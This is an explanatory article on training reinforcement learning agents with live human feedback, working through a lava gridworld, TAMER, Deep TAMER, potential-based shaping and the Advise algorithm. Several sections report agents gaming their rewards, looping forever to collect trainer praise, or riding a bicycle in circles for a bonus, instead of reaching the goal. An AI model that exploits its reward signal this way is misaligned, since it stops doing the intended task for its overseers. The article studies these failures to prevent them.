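# Human feedback as a safety signal in interactive reinforcement learning

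## How a person trains an agent while it acts

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person called the trainer watches the agent as it learns and praises or punishes an action, supplies a better one, or blocks one that would do damage. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that people might teach a machine as they teach a child, and to the "Advice Taker", a program John McCarthy described in 1959 that was meant to learn by being told. Robotics laboratories now use live human feedback to train physical machines, which can break something or hurt someone if they make a wrong movement.

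### States, actions and rewards

At each step the agent is in some state s, such as a position on a map or the image from a camera. It takes an action a, the environment moves it to a new state, and it receives a reward, a single number r = R(s, a). The agent chooses actions using its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discounted sum is the return:

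G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and near 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets discounting as assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 if it comes on the first move and 0.66 on the fifth, so the agent gains by reaching it sooner.

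The return depends on chance and on the policy, so algorithms work with its expected value. Most of them use one or more of these quantities:

V(s) = the expected G when the agent starts in s and follows π

Q(s, a) = the expected G when the agent starts in s, takes a first, and follows π from then on

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the value of a state, and Q is the value of an action. In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) interpret the advantage, A, as a measure of whether the chosen action does better or worse than expected.

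Some algorithms, most famously Q-learning, estimate Q for each action and usually pick the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Actor-critic methods combine the two, with a "critic" that estimates values and an "actor" that uses those estimates to adjust the policy.

### A small grid with lava

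Researchers often try out safety ideas on small grids, where they can list every state and every action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a suite of such tests in which the agent occupies one cell and can move to the four cells next to it. The experiments in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) use a grid of five cells by five, with one goal and one cell of lava. Take a grid of that size, with the agent starting at S, the lava at L and the goal at G:

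```
5   .   .   .   .   .
4   .   .   .   .   .
3   .   .   .   .   .
2   .   .   .   .   .
1   S   .   L   .   G
    a   b   c   d   e
```

The run ends when the agent enters either the goal (e1), which gives a reward of +1, or the lava (c1), which gives −200. Every other cell gives 0, and moving into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. The straight line to the goal goes through the lava, so the shortest safe route takes six moves, going up to row 2, across above the lava and back down.

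The cell b1, just left of the lava, shows what the definitions mean. For an agent that plays perfectly from then on, with γ = 0.9, V(b1) is 0.656 and the four moves have these values:

| Move from b1 | Where it leads | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | b2, on the shortest route | 0.656 | 0 |
| Down | into the wall, still in b1 | 0.590 | −0.066 |
| Left | back to a1 | 0.531 | −0.125 |
| Right | into the lava | −200 | −200.656 |

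Advantages depend on the policy as well as on the action. Suppose a beginner chooses at random in b1 and plays perfectly everywhere else. Its V(b1) is about −64 because it often walks into the lava, and bumping into the wall has an advantage of about +6. The bump was a small mistake for the perfect agent, but it is better than what the beginner usually does in b1.

### Scoring a step, replacing it, stopping it

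Suppose the agent in b1 moves left, back to a1, and the trainer presses a button worth −1. This is evaluative feedback, a score for the step the agent has just taken, given after the environment has responded. Poole and Lee list several channels for such a signal, including a button, a simple word, a facial expression, tone of voice, and brain activity picked up by electrodes. Whatever the channel, the score carries little information. The agent cannot tell from a −1 for going left which of the other three moves would have been better, and when it acts several times a second, it may not even be clear which move the trainer meant. The best-known early method of this type is TAMER. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes it as a method in which trainers give numeric feedback while the learner acts.

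The trainer could instead respond to the same move with the word "up". This is corrective feedback, which gives the agent the action it should have taken. The agent is now in a1, so the algorithm has to attach the advice to the previous state, b1. Najar and Chetouani use this timing to distinguish corrective feedback from guidance, which comes before the action it concerns.

A correction gives the agent more information than a score does, but the trainer has to know the right action as well as recognise a wrong one. *CueLearner* (2025) tries a compromise called relative feedback. The trainer picks from a few options that indicate how the action should change, which is about as easy as giving a score and still shows the agent which way to adjust.

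Robot trainers often intervene by taking the controls. A trainer might take over the agent in b1, drive it to b2, c2 and d2, and then hand back control. The trainer's moves replace the agent's own in the environment, and the agent receives a record of them. It can also learn from the fact that someone took over. According to the survey of earlier work in *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on a robot-training system, the RLIF method turns the start of a takeover into a negative reward, while HIL-SERL stores the trainer's moves for later learning. A takeover can therefore serve as a score, a correction, or both, depending on the algorithm.

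A veto comes earlier than any of these, because the trainer blocks an action before it reaches the environment. In the procedure described in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), the trainer sees the current state and the agent's proposed action at each step. If the trainer judges the action catastrophic, the environment receives a safe action instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the ordinary reward. For example, if the agent in b1 proposes to move right into the lava, the trainer might substitute "up". The agent then moves to b2 and receives a penalty for having proposed "right".

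Substitution is one way to stop a step. In *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) distinguish substitution from action masking, which restricts the agent to safe actions before it chooses. Under masking, the agent in b1 would choose from three moves and need no penalty, because it could never propose the fourth.

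### Faster learning and the prevention of harm

People step in during training when the agent's exploration becomes "unsafe or unproductive", as *UniIntervene++* describes it.

On the grid, every cell except the lava gives the beginner a reward of 0 until it happens to reach e1, so for a long time the rewards don't show which paths are promising. A trainer who scores each move towards the goal provides that information. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe human guidance as a remedy for unproductive exploration, where rewards are rare, the space of states is large, and the agent may settle into a mediocre habit that it cannot get out of without help.

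To prevent harm, the trainer must keep the agent out of harmful states during training, even if the finished agent would behave well. Gu and colleagues call this stage safe exploration and place it before the stages in which a robot learns human values and works alongside people.

Feedback that helps the agent learn may not keep it safe, and vice versa. If the trainer presses −1 after the agent has fallen into the lava, the agent may learn faster, but the feedback comes too late to prevent the fall. A trainer who only vetoes moves into c1 may keep the agent safe while it wanders for hours without reaching the goal. *OHP-RL* (2026) belongs to a line of robotics research that tries to achieve both learning and safety by building human takeovers into reinforcement learning, so that the robot explores safely and keeps improving beyond what the trainer showed it.

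Which purpose matters more depends on how bad the agent's mistakes can be. Saunders and colleagues distinguish sub-optimal actions from catastrophic ones, which the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. In their example, a car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian. They give no formula for catastrophe and let the overseer judge which actions qualify. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* makes the same distinction in its grids, where running out of time after fifty steps is an acceptable failure but touching the lava is not.

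The −200 does not fully capture this difference, even though no run can earn more than 1, because an agent that maximises expected reward will still accept a small enough risk of disaster for a small gain. Suppose the floor at c2 is slippery, so that an agent crossing above the lava sometimes slides into it. The agent could detour through row 3, which takes eight moves instead of six and lowers the return from 0.59 to 0.48. If the chance of slipping is below about 1 in 1,300, the shorter route has the higher expected return, so the agent would take the risk to arrive two moves sooner. A trainer who regards the lava as catastrophic would not. A larger penalty would only lower the chance of slipping at which the agent starts to prefer the shorter route.

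### Why trial and error has to meet the danger first

A closer look at Q-learning shows why the agent cannot manage without help here. After each step the algorithm corrects its estimate for the action just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Every estimate starts at 0. In b1 all four moves therefore have the same estimate, and the agent has a one in four chance of stepping right. If it does, and α is 0.5, its estimate for that move drops from 0 to −100, which gives it reason to choose other moves from then on. The estimate could not have dropped before the fall, because only the fall produced the −200.

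One fall is not always enough to teach the agent to avoid the lava. The agent can enter the lava from b1, c2 or d1, and a plain table of values has a separate entry for each, so a fall from b1 leaves the other two entries at 0. An agent that uses a neural network can apply what it learns from one fall to similar situations. This is why Saunders and colleagues say that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent (one that does not learn to predict how its environment works) will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one.

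Continued exploration adds to the danger, because learning agents commonly take an occasional random action to discover better ones. If that happens on 10 percent of steps, an agent standing in c2 moves down into the lava about once in forty visits, even after it has learned what is there. The number of such accidents grows quickly in larger environments. Saunders and colleagues defined certain outcomes in three Atari games as catastrophes, and agents without human oversight caused more than ten thousand of them in each game.

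Saunders and colleagues consider several ways to give an agent some knowledge of danger in advance. It can make its mistakes in a simulator, but the simulation has to resemble the real world closely, and for many tasks people cannot be simulated realistically. It can begin by imitating a careful human, which is a much safer start, but small departures from the human's behaviour can still cause accidents, and later reinforcement learning can bring the dangerous actions back. An agent that learns a model of its environment may also foresee dangers it has not yet met. On the grid, a single line of code forbidding c1 would work as well as any trainer. Hand-written rules fail where accidents are too varied to list, and a person watching the agent is most useful there, even though people also miss things and react late.

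### Live feedback and the comparison of finished outputs

Human feedback is also used to train chatbots, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that grew partly out of the work on live trainers. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists TAMER among the first papers with a similar approach and uses a 2017 study by Paul Christiano and colleagues as its main reference. In that study, people compared short segments of an agent's behaviour, a separate model learned from the comparisons to predict reward, and the agent maximised the predicted reward. The reward model learned asynchronously, so people did not have to respond as the agent acted.

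*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes questions in which a person compares two trajectories, or recorded stretches of behaviour, and says which is better or that they are equally good. For language models, the two items are usually complete answers to the same prompt. Metz and colleagues consider this format very limited compared with the many ways people give feedback to one another.

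On the grid, a person might compare a run that ended in the lava on the second move with one in which the agent wandered for fifty steps and never found the goal. Most people would prefer the second run, and that preference would teach the agent something about lava. But people compare the runs only after both are over, so they can't block a step in either. This often matters little when training a chatbot, because a bad answer reaches only the person who rates it. It matters more with a robot arm, because an arm that swings too far will have hit whatever was in its way before anyone compares the runs.

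## Praise and punishment used as reward

The simplest way for an agent to learn from a trainer's scores is to treat them as extra reward. If a step earns r from the environment and the trainer presses a button worth h, the agent receives r + h, and Q-learning or any other algorithm runs as before. But the algorithm adds up scores over time, so a trainer who praises the same step ten times adds h to the total ten times.

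### A loop that pays better than the goal

Put the agent in c2, just above the lava and three steps from the goal, which is worth +1. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away, and γ is 0.9. An agent that walks straight there collects the trainer's +1 three times, and the goal's +1 with the last step:

1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × (1 + 1) = 3.52

An agent that steps forward to d2, back to c2, forward again and so on for ever collects +1 on every other step:

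1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

An agent that maximises its return will therefore never reach the goal. It can get a slightly higher return, 5.74, by walking to within one step of the goal and hovering there.

The reward for reaching the goal would have to exceed about 3.7 here before entering the goal beats hovering beside it. That threshold rises to about 49 with γ at 0.99, and with no discounting no reward is large enough. Punishing retreat works better than raising the goal reward. If each step away earns −1, the loop from c2 is worth only 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or about 0.53, so the agent walks to the goal.

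Trainers seldom balance praise and punishment. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone added up the scores that 46 people gave while training agents on two tasks, Tetris and Mountain Car. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. All but one of the trainers gave more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone call the consequence the "positive circuits" problem.

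Knox and Stone trained reinforcement learning agents to maximise models of the scores given by the 19 Mountain Car trainers, using discount factors from 0 to 1. With no discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car failed to reach the hilltop within the 400-step limit. At a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of them did. The five undiscounted agents that Knox and Stone watched all went round in circles. With every model, the undiscounted agent also collected more predicted praise per run than the agent that maximised only the next score, so the fault lay in the objective rather than the learning algorithm. However, the trainers had given their scores to agents that maximised only the next score, and they might have scored a more far-sighted agent differently.

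### Extra reward that cancels out

Programmers who write extra rewards by hand have run into the same problem. In a well-known case from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for making progress on a bicycle, and it rode in circles to collect the bonus. According to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, that failure prompted Ng, Harada and Russell to work out in 1999 which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a number φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

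F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra reward is

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] = γ³φ(s₃) − φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last terms remain. If the run ends in a terminal state, the designer sets the potential there to 0. If the run never ends, γ shrinks the last term to 0, as long as the potentials are bounded. Either way, the agent's total extra reward is −φ(s₀), whatever it does. The value of every action in a state s changes by the same amount, −φ(s), so the actions' ranking stays the same.

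On the grid, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the goal:

| Step | Extra reward F |
|---|---|
| From three steps away to two | 1.2 |
| From two steps away to one | 1.1 |
| From one step away into the goal | 1.0 |
| From two steps away back to three | −0.7 |

Walking to the goal from c2 now earns 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1.0 = 3.0 in extra reward, and stepping forward and back for ever also earns 3.0. Walking to the goal is better because it also earns the goal's own +1, worth 0.81 by the time the agent gets there. A single trip round the loop still earns 0.57 in extra reward. Bahrpeyma points out that people often misstate the theorem: a loop can earn extra reward, but over the long run it can't earn more than any other behaviour.

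Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that no other extra reward attached to individual steps is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for Q-learning with a table, adding F has the same effect as starting the estimates for each state at φ(s) instead of 0. The potential therefore influences where the agent looks first, and experience gradually overrides it.

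Live praise rarely has this form, because a person pressing the button judges the action and doesn't keep a running total that has to balance. To produce the table above, a trainer would have to give slightly less for each successive step toward the goal, subtract 0.7 for a retreat, and give 0.3 to an agent that bumped into a wall three steps from the goal. The trainer would also have to give a bonus of 3 for a step into the lava from c2, because the lava, like the goal, is a terminal state with a potential of 0. The environment's −200 would far outweigh that bonus.

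The guarantee also limits what a trainer can teach. In the case of the slippery floor at c2, the agent's best policy was to take the short route whenever the chance of sliding into the lava was small enough, but the trainer still preferred the detour. Potential-based praise could help the agent find the short route sooner, but it could not teach the agent to take the detour, because that would mean changing the best policy.

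### TAMER: predicting the trainer's score

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, removed the loop by changing what the agent maximises. In their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the agent ignores the environment's reward. They assume the trainer has in mind some score H(s, a) for each action in each state. The agent learns an estimate of that score, written Ĥ(s, a), and chooses the action with the highest estimate.

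The first job is to fit the estimate. In its simplest form, Ĥ is a weighted sum of features that describe the state and the action. When the trainer gives a score h, the algorithm compares it with the prediction and shifts the weights to reduce the error. For a plain table of states and actions, the update would be

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)]

This is the Q-learning update with γ set to 0, which removes the term for the value of the next state. The result is ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples. The algorithm makes no update when the trainer gives no feedback, because a silent trainer may not be watching.

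Next, the algorithm must determine which action a score refers to. In Tetris, Knox and Stone's agent placed less than one piece per second, so the trainer could score each placement. The Mountain Car agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can respond. TAMER therefore assumes a probability distribution for the trainer's delay and gives each recent action a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer meant it. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that any delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the trainer presses the button just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier, less than the minimum delay. The action before it gets a quarter of the credit, and the two before that get three-eighths each. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the blended prediction for those actions moves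 towards h.

Finally, the agent chooses the action with the highest predicted score. If the trainer knows which actions are good, the agent needs no random exploration, because repeated punishment will eventually lower a bad action's predicted score below that of another action, which the agent will then try.

On a grid with lava, that way of exploring can be dangerous, because punishing the agent for a harmless mistake can push it towards a fatal move it has not tried. Suppose the trainer has punished the agent in b1 for going left and for bumping into the wall, but has not yet scored the other two moves. In a plain table, those two moves still have a value of 0, higher than the punished ones, so the agent is as likely to go right, into the lava, as to go up.

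Nine people trained the TAMER agents to play Tetris, using two keys for praise and punishment. By the third game the agents were clearing an average of about 66 lines. The best comparable program that also learned step by step reached 50 lines after 120 games. Programs that searched over whole policies eventually did far better. One cleared more than 586,000 lines per game, but it needed 3,000 games and learned nothing in the first 500. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

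In Mountain Car, with 19 trainers, the agents did better than a well-tuned reinforcement learner for the first five runs and about as well after that. Performance depended heavily on the trainer, as agents with the five best trainers beat the reinforcement learner throughout and those with the five worst did somewhat worse than it. Programming knowledge made little difference, since the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

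### Looking one step ahead

A TAMER agent cannot get caught in the loop at c2, because it compares only the predicted scores of the actions available in its current state and never adds scores together. In c2 the step towards the goal has a predicted score of 1 and the step back to b2 has 0, so the agent goes forward. In d2 it makes the same comparison and goes forward again. It would still reach the goal if the trainer gave 5 for a step forward and 4 for a step back. The predictions don't have to be accurate, as long as they rank the actions in each state as the trainer would.

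The agent could still get stuck in a loop if the trainer mistakenly gave the highest score in d2 to the step back, but generous scoring alone would not cause this.

A drawback of TAMER is that the trainer has to look ahead and score each action by where it will eventually lead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single reward at the goal spreads backwards through the estimates until it reaches the first move. TAMER does not spread rewards this way, so a trainer who praises only the arrival at e1 teaches the agent nothing about how to leave a1. In Mountain Car, the car must sometimes drive away from the hilltop to build up speed, and a trainer who praises only movement towards the hilltop will teach it to get stuck. Knox and Stone consider this foresight the strength of human feedback, since a person who understands the task can judge a move long before its result appears. They also name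 cases where the method may need changing, such as when the agent's behaviour is partly hidden or its effects come late, which are often the cases where harm is hard to foresee.

A model of immediate scores also captures which actions to take but not the goal they serve. If someone walled off d2, a TAMER agent would keep trying the old route until the trainer taught it another. An agent that had learned the value of the goal could look for a new route.

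Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that earlier researchers had tended to build short-sighted agents without commenting on it. Discount factors are rarely below 0.9 with programmed rewards, but systems that learned from human scores had used values as low as 0.7. One project used 0.99, but its agent acted every five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13 percent of its value.

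The same article shows that a far-sighted agent can learn from human scores if the task never ends. The loop earns more than reaching the goal because reaching the goal ends the praise. If entering e1 instead sent the agent back to c2 and the scoring continued, walking would earn praise on every step, for a total of about 13, compared with at most 5.7 for the loop. Knox and Stone report the first successful learning of this kind, using an algorithm they call VI-TAMER, and evidence that looking ahead gave the agent a higher-level understanding of the task. The success depended on the agent updating its estimates for every state at once, which is practical only in small environments. When it mostly updated states near its current position, the trainers' generous scoring caused problems again.

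### Deep TAMER

The original TAMER agents worked from a short list of features that a programmer had chosen. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum of those features with a neural network so that an agent could learn from images. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where the agent sees two successive screens, or 51,200 numbers in total. A trainer can't provide enough scores to train a large network from scratch, so they first trained part of the network to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers. Only a small network on top of that part then had to learn from the trainer's scores.

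They also stored every score and reused it repeatedly. Their trainers gave a score about once every 25 time steps, while the algorithm ran an extra update from stored scores every ten steps. A 15-minute session produced around 1,000 scores.

Deep TAMER also handles late feedback differently. TAMER fits the blended prediction for several actions to the trainer's score, while Deep TAMER fits the prediction for each action separately, giving more weight to actions the trainer was more likely to have meant. The assumed delay ranged from a fraction of a second to four seconds, so at 20 steps per second, a single score applied to more than 70 actions, most of them unrelated to it. This still worked better than a distribution concentrated on short delays, because the trainers tended to wait until they had seen how many pins fell. They could score results because a throw in Bowling produces one within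 seconds. In a game with a longer gap between action and result, they would have had to judge the action itself.

Each of nine trainers played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained an agent for 15. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine agents finished with higher scores than their trainers. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares such trainers to sports coaches, who can improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images, and deep reinforcement learning agents of the time scored between 35 and 70 out of 270 after days of training. Warnell and colleagues tested only Bowling, which suits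 the method unusually well because it has four actions and anyone can count the fallen pins.

### Using both signals

An agent that ignores the environment's reward wastes information when that reward is available. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe human scores as rich but flawed, and programmed reward as poor in information but flawless, since it defines the task. They tried eight ways of combining the two, which they call TAMER+RL. In each case a person had already trained a TAMER agent on Mountain Car, and a reinforcement learner then used the finished model Ĥ while it learned from the environment's reward for 500 runs. They repeated everything with two models, a typical one and the best of the 19. Five of the designs show the range of results:

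| Where the trainer's model enters | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of action, as a bias | Choose the action with the highest Q + wĤ, with w fading | Most reward over the 500 runs |
| Choice of action, all or nothing | Follow the TAMER agent with probability p, with p fading | Second best |
| Reward | Learn from R + wĤ, with w fading | Better than the learner alone |
| Reward, as a potential | Use the highest Ĥ in each state as φ(s) | Least influence of the eight |
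| Input to the learner | Add Ĥ as one more feature | Worse than the learner alone |

Adding the model's predictions to the reward worked well here, though it causes problems elsewhere. The weight on the predictions fell by 2 percent after every run, leaving 13 percent of its original value after 100 runs, so a loop of praised actions could not keep yielding reward. Mountain Car also subtracts 1 from the agent's reward for every step, and the model never predicted a score above 1. With any weight below 1, each extra step would therefore have reduced the agent's total reward.

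A different advantage of biasing the choice of action is that human praise never enters the sum that the agent maximises. The bias steers the agent towards moves the trainer would like, but the estimates of Q come entirely from the environment's reward.

The potential's poor performance supports the earlier point about live praise. Knox and Stone suggest that trainers' scores contain information about which action is better in a given state, but hardly any about which states are better than others, which is the only kind a potential can use. They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use comparisons between states.

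The agent's initial estimates also affected how well it learned. Without human help, it did best when all its estimates started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where every outcome is negative. With most of the combinations, starting at 0 hurt performance. The agent tried the moves the trainer favoured, found that they were worse than 0, and lowered its estimates for them. Its estimates for untried moves stayed at 0, so those moves looked better. Knox and Stone got better results by starting the estimates at about −120, roughly what a decent policy earns.

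The fading weight has the same safety drawback as potential-based shaping, because the programmed reward ultimately determines which behavior is best. This is right if the trainer's scores were only a flawed guide to that reward. But if the trainer was punishing something dangerous that the programmer had left out, fading the weight removes that warning along with the trainer's mistakes.

### What has changed since 2025

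Many systems now revise their extra rewards while the agent is learning, which has made it harder to tell which of them the 1999 theorem covers. Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review introduces its own classification, based on what happens to the task's reward. A system may add a changing term to that reward, replace it with a learned one (as RLHF does when the reward model is retrained), or reassign it to different steps or goals. It may also leave the reward alone and guide the agent by other means, such as influencing its choice of actions. The classification is useful because the theorems about shaping apply directly only to systems that add a term. By this definition, the fading reward bonus in TAMER+RL is an added term, while the bias on the choice of action is guidance by other means. A plain TAMER agent discards the task's reward, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

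Even an added term needs care if it changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee holds even if the potential changes at every step, provided that each state's potential is the value it had when the agent was there. A trainer's feedback could therefore, in principle, keep revising the potential. But many modern agents store past steps and learn from them again later. If the program then recalculates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old value for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel, and Bahrpeyma warns that the guarantee is lost.

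Forbes and colleagues published a correction in 2025 that lets the extra reward depend on the action, as human praise does. If an action is worse than the policy's average, measured by the task's own reward, their method removes enough of the bonus to keep it worse. If the action is at least as good as average, the method adds to the bonus where necessary. They designed the method for rewards that encourage curiosity. Applied to a trainer's praise, it would depend on the agent's own estimates of value, which are least reliable early in training, when the trainer's help matters most.

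In *CueLearner*, the trainer gives relative feedback, such as "more to the left", and a neural network learns to predict these adjustments. When the agent proposes an action, the network adjusts it, then adjusts the result, and repeats this until the changes become small or it reaches a set limit. The agent uses this help on every second run for a limited period and learns from the environment's reward throughout. As with the bias in TAMER+RL, the trainer's input affects which actions the agent tries but is not added to the reward, so it can't create a cycle of actions that the agent could repeat to collect more reward.

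The experiments compared relative feedback, given as directions, with scores and with demonstrations, in which the teacher supplies the right action. On a simulated billiards table, 500 to 1,000 directions cut training time by about a third, as did five times as many scores. In a navigation task for a four-legged robot, 350 to 500 directions were enough, compared with 3,000 to 4,000 scores or 50 to 100 demonstrations. A program supplied all of these labels, so the figures reflect how much information each kind of label carries but not human error. In a final test, the researchers gave 500 directions themselves in under 40 minutes, about five seconds each. The robot, trained this way entirely in simulation, then got through real obstacle courses with a few minor scrapes.

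Relative feedback can also repair a finished policy, within limits. When the researchers rotated the simulated robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its collision rate rose from 2 to 24 percent, and 500 labels reduced it to 15 percent. In a very different building with narrow corridors and doorways, the robot collided in 4 percent of runs without adjustments. Allowing the network to adjust the robot's direction by up to 60 degrees raised that rate to 8 percent, and allowing it to turn the robot in any direction raised it to 21 percent.

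## Praise and punishment read as a judgement of the policy

A trainer who presses +1 may mean "that was right". Several algorithms treat the press as evidence about which action the trainer wants. Praise for going up from b1 then makes the agent more confident that up is the right action there. It adds nothing to a running total, so the agent gains nothing by repeating a loop of praised steps.

### Labels as evidence

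Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced the Advise algorithm in *Policy Shaping* (2013). After each action, the trainer may label it "right" or "wrong". Advise assumes that each label is correct with probability C, the trainer's accuracy, and that the trainer's mistakes are independent.

Suppose an action has collected u "right" labels and v "wrong" ones. If the action really is right, the probability of those labels is proportional to C^u (1 − C)^v. If it is wrong, the two exponents change places. Before any labels arrive, the agent considers both possibilities equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

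P(right) = C^u (1 − C)^v / [C^u (1 − C)^v + (1 − C)^u C^v]

Dividing top and bottom by C^v (1 − C)^v leaves only the surplus of "right" over "wrong" labels, Δ = u − v:

P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. Twelve "right" labels and ten "wrong" ones give the same value as two "right" labels alone.

Griffith and colleagues also assume that the trainer has a single best action in mind for each state, so praise for one action counts against the others. Each action then gets a weight of (C / (1 − C))^Δ. Suppose C = 0.8 and the trainer has labelled two moves in b1, "up" as right once and "left" as wrong once. The weights are 4 for up, 1/4 for left and 1 for each of the other two moves, so the probabilities are 64, 4, 16 and 16 percent. One of the moves at 16 percent leads into the lava. Labels come after the action, so the trainer can't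 mark that move as wrong until the agent has made it.

Advise runs alongside an ordinary reinforcement learner, which uses the environment's reward to estimate how likely each action is to be the best. The agent multiplies this probability by the one based on the trainer's labels, then rescales the results to add up to 1. On the grid with the slippery floor, suppose the agent's own experience gives the short route across c2 a 90 percent chance of being best and the detour 10 percent. Two "right" labels for the detour raise its chance to 64 percent. If further experience makes the agent 99.9 percent sure of the short route, the same two labels leave the detour with less than 2 percent. A trainer who objects to an action that earns high reward therefore has to keep objecting as the agent gains experience.

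### When the assumed accuracy is wrong

At C = 0.5 the formula gives 0.5 for any set of labels, so the agent ignores the trainer. If C is estimated too low, the agent gives good advice too little weight.

If the agent overestimates the trainer's accuracy, a single wrong label can strongly mislead it. If the trainer is right 80 percent of the time and the agent assumes 99 percent, one label makes the agent 99 percent confident about whether an action is good, although one label in five is wrong. An agent that has wrongly learned to avoid a good action will rarely take it again, so the trainer has few chances to correct the error.

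The worst case is a trainer whose accuracy is below one half, perhaps because they have mixed up the two buttons. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.3 but the agent assumes 0.8. Ten labels for a right action will contain about three "right" and seven "wrong", a surplus of −4, and the agent will give the action a 0.4 percent chance of being right. More labels will only increase its confidence in the wrong answer. Given the true accuracy, the agent could invert the labels and learn from them, so later algorithms try to estimate each trainer's accuracy.

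Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man on a grid of five cells by five and Frogger on one of four by four. A program that knew the best action in every state played the trainer, so that they could control how often labels came and how often they were correct. They compared Advise with three methods from the work on TAMER+RL: a bias on the choice of action, an all-or-nothing switch to the trainer's preferred action, and extra reward. The figures give the total reward over 300 games, on a scale where 0 is the score of an agent without a trainer and 1 is the maximum:

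| Labels | Game | Advise | Bias | Switch | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every action, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| On half, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| On a tenth, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
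| On every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |

Advise did best in most cases, and with nearly random labels it did almost no harm. However, the researchers gave it the true value of C in every test, while they left the other methods at settings chosen for perfect labels. Part of its lead therefore came from knowing how accurate the trainer was. When Griffith and colleagues tried other settings for the bias in Pac-Man with 55 percent accuracy, the best result came from ignoring the trainer altogether.

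Advise still helped when Frogger was enlarged to more than 33,000 states with no change to the settings, but the other three methods made almost no difference. Their influence fades at a fixed rate, which was too fast now that the agent needed longer to learn the game. The right value of Advise's parameter C depends only on the trainer, so it stays the same when the task grows.

In a further test, the trainer's accuracy was 0.8, but the agent assumed a different value. When it assumed 0.55, it lost nearly all the benefit of the feedback. When it assumed 1.0, it learned faster. Griffith and colleagues recommend a slight overestimate, but warn that this can lead to a worse policy if labels are rare. Their advice suits games in which a bad move loses points and forces a restart. If the trainer mistakenly labels an action "right" when it does lasting damage, an agent that trusts the trainer too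 much will repeat it.

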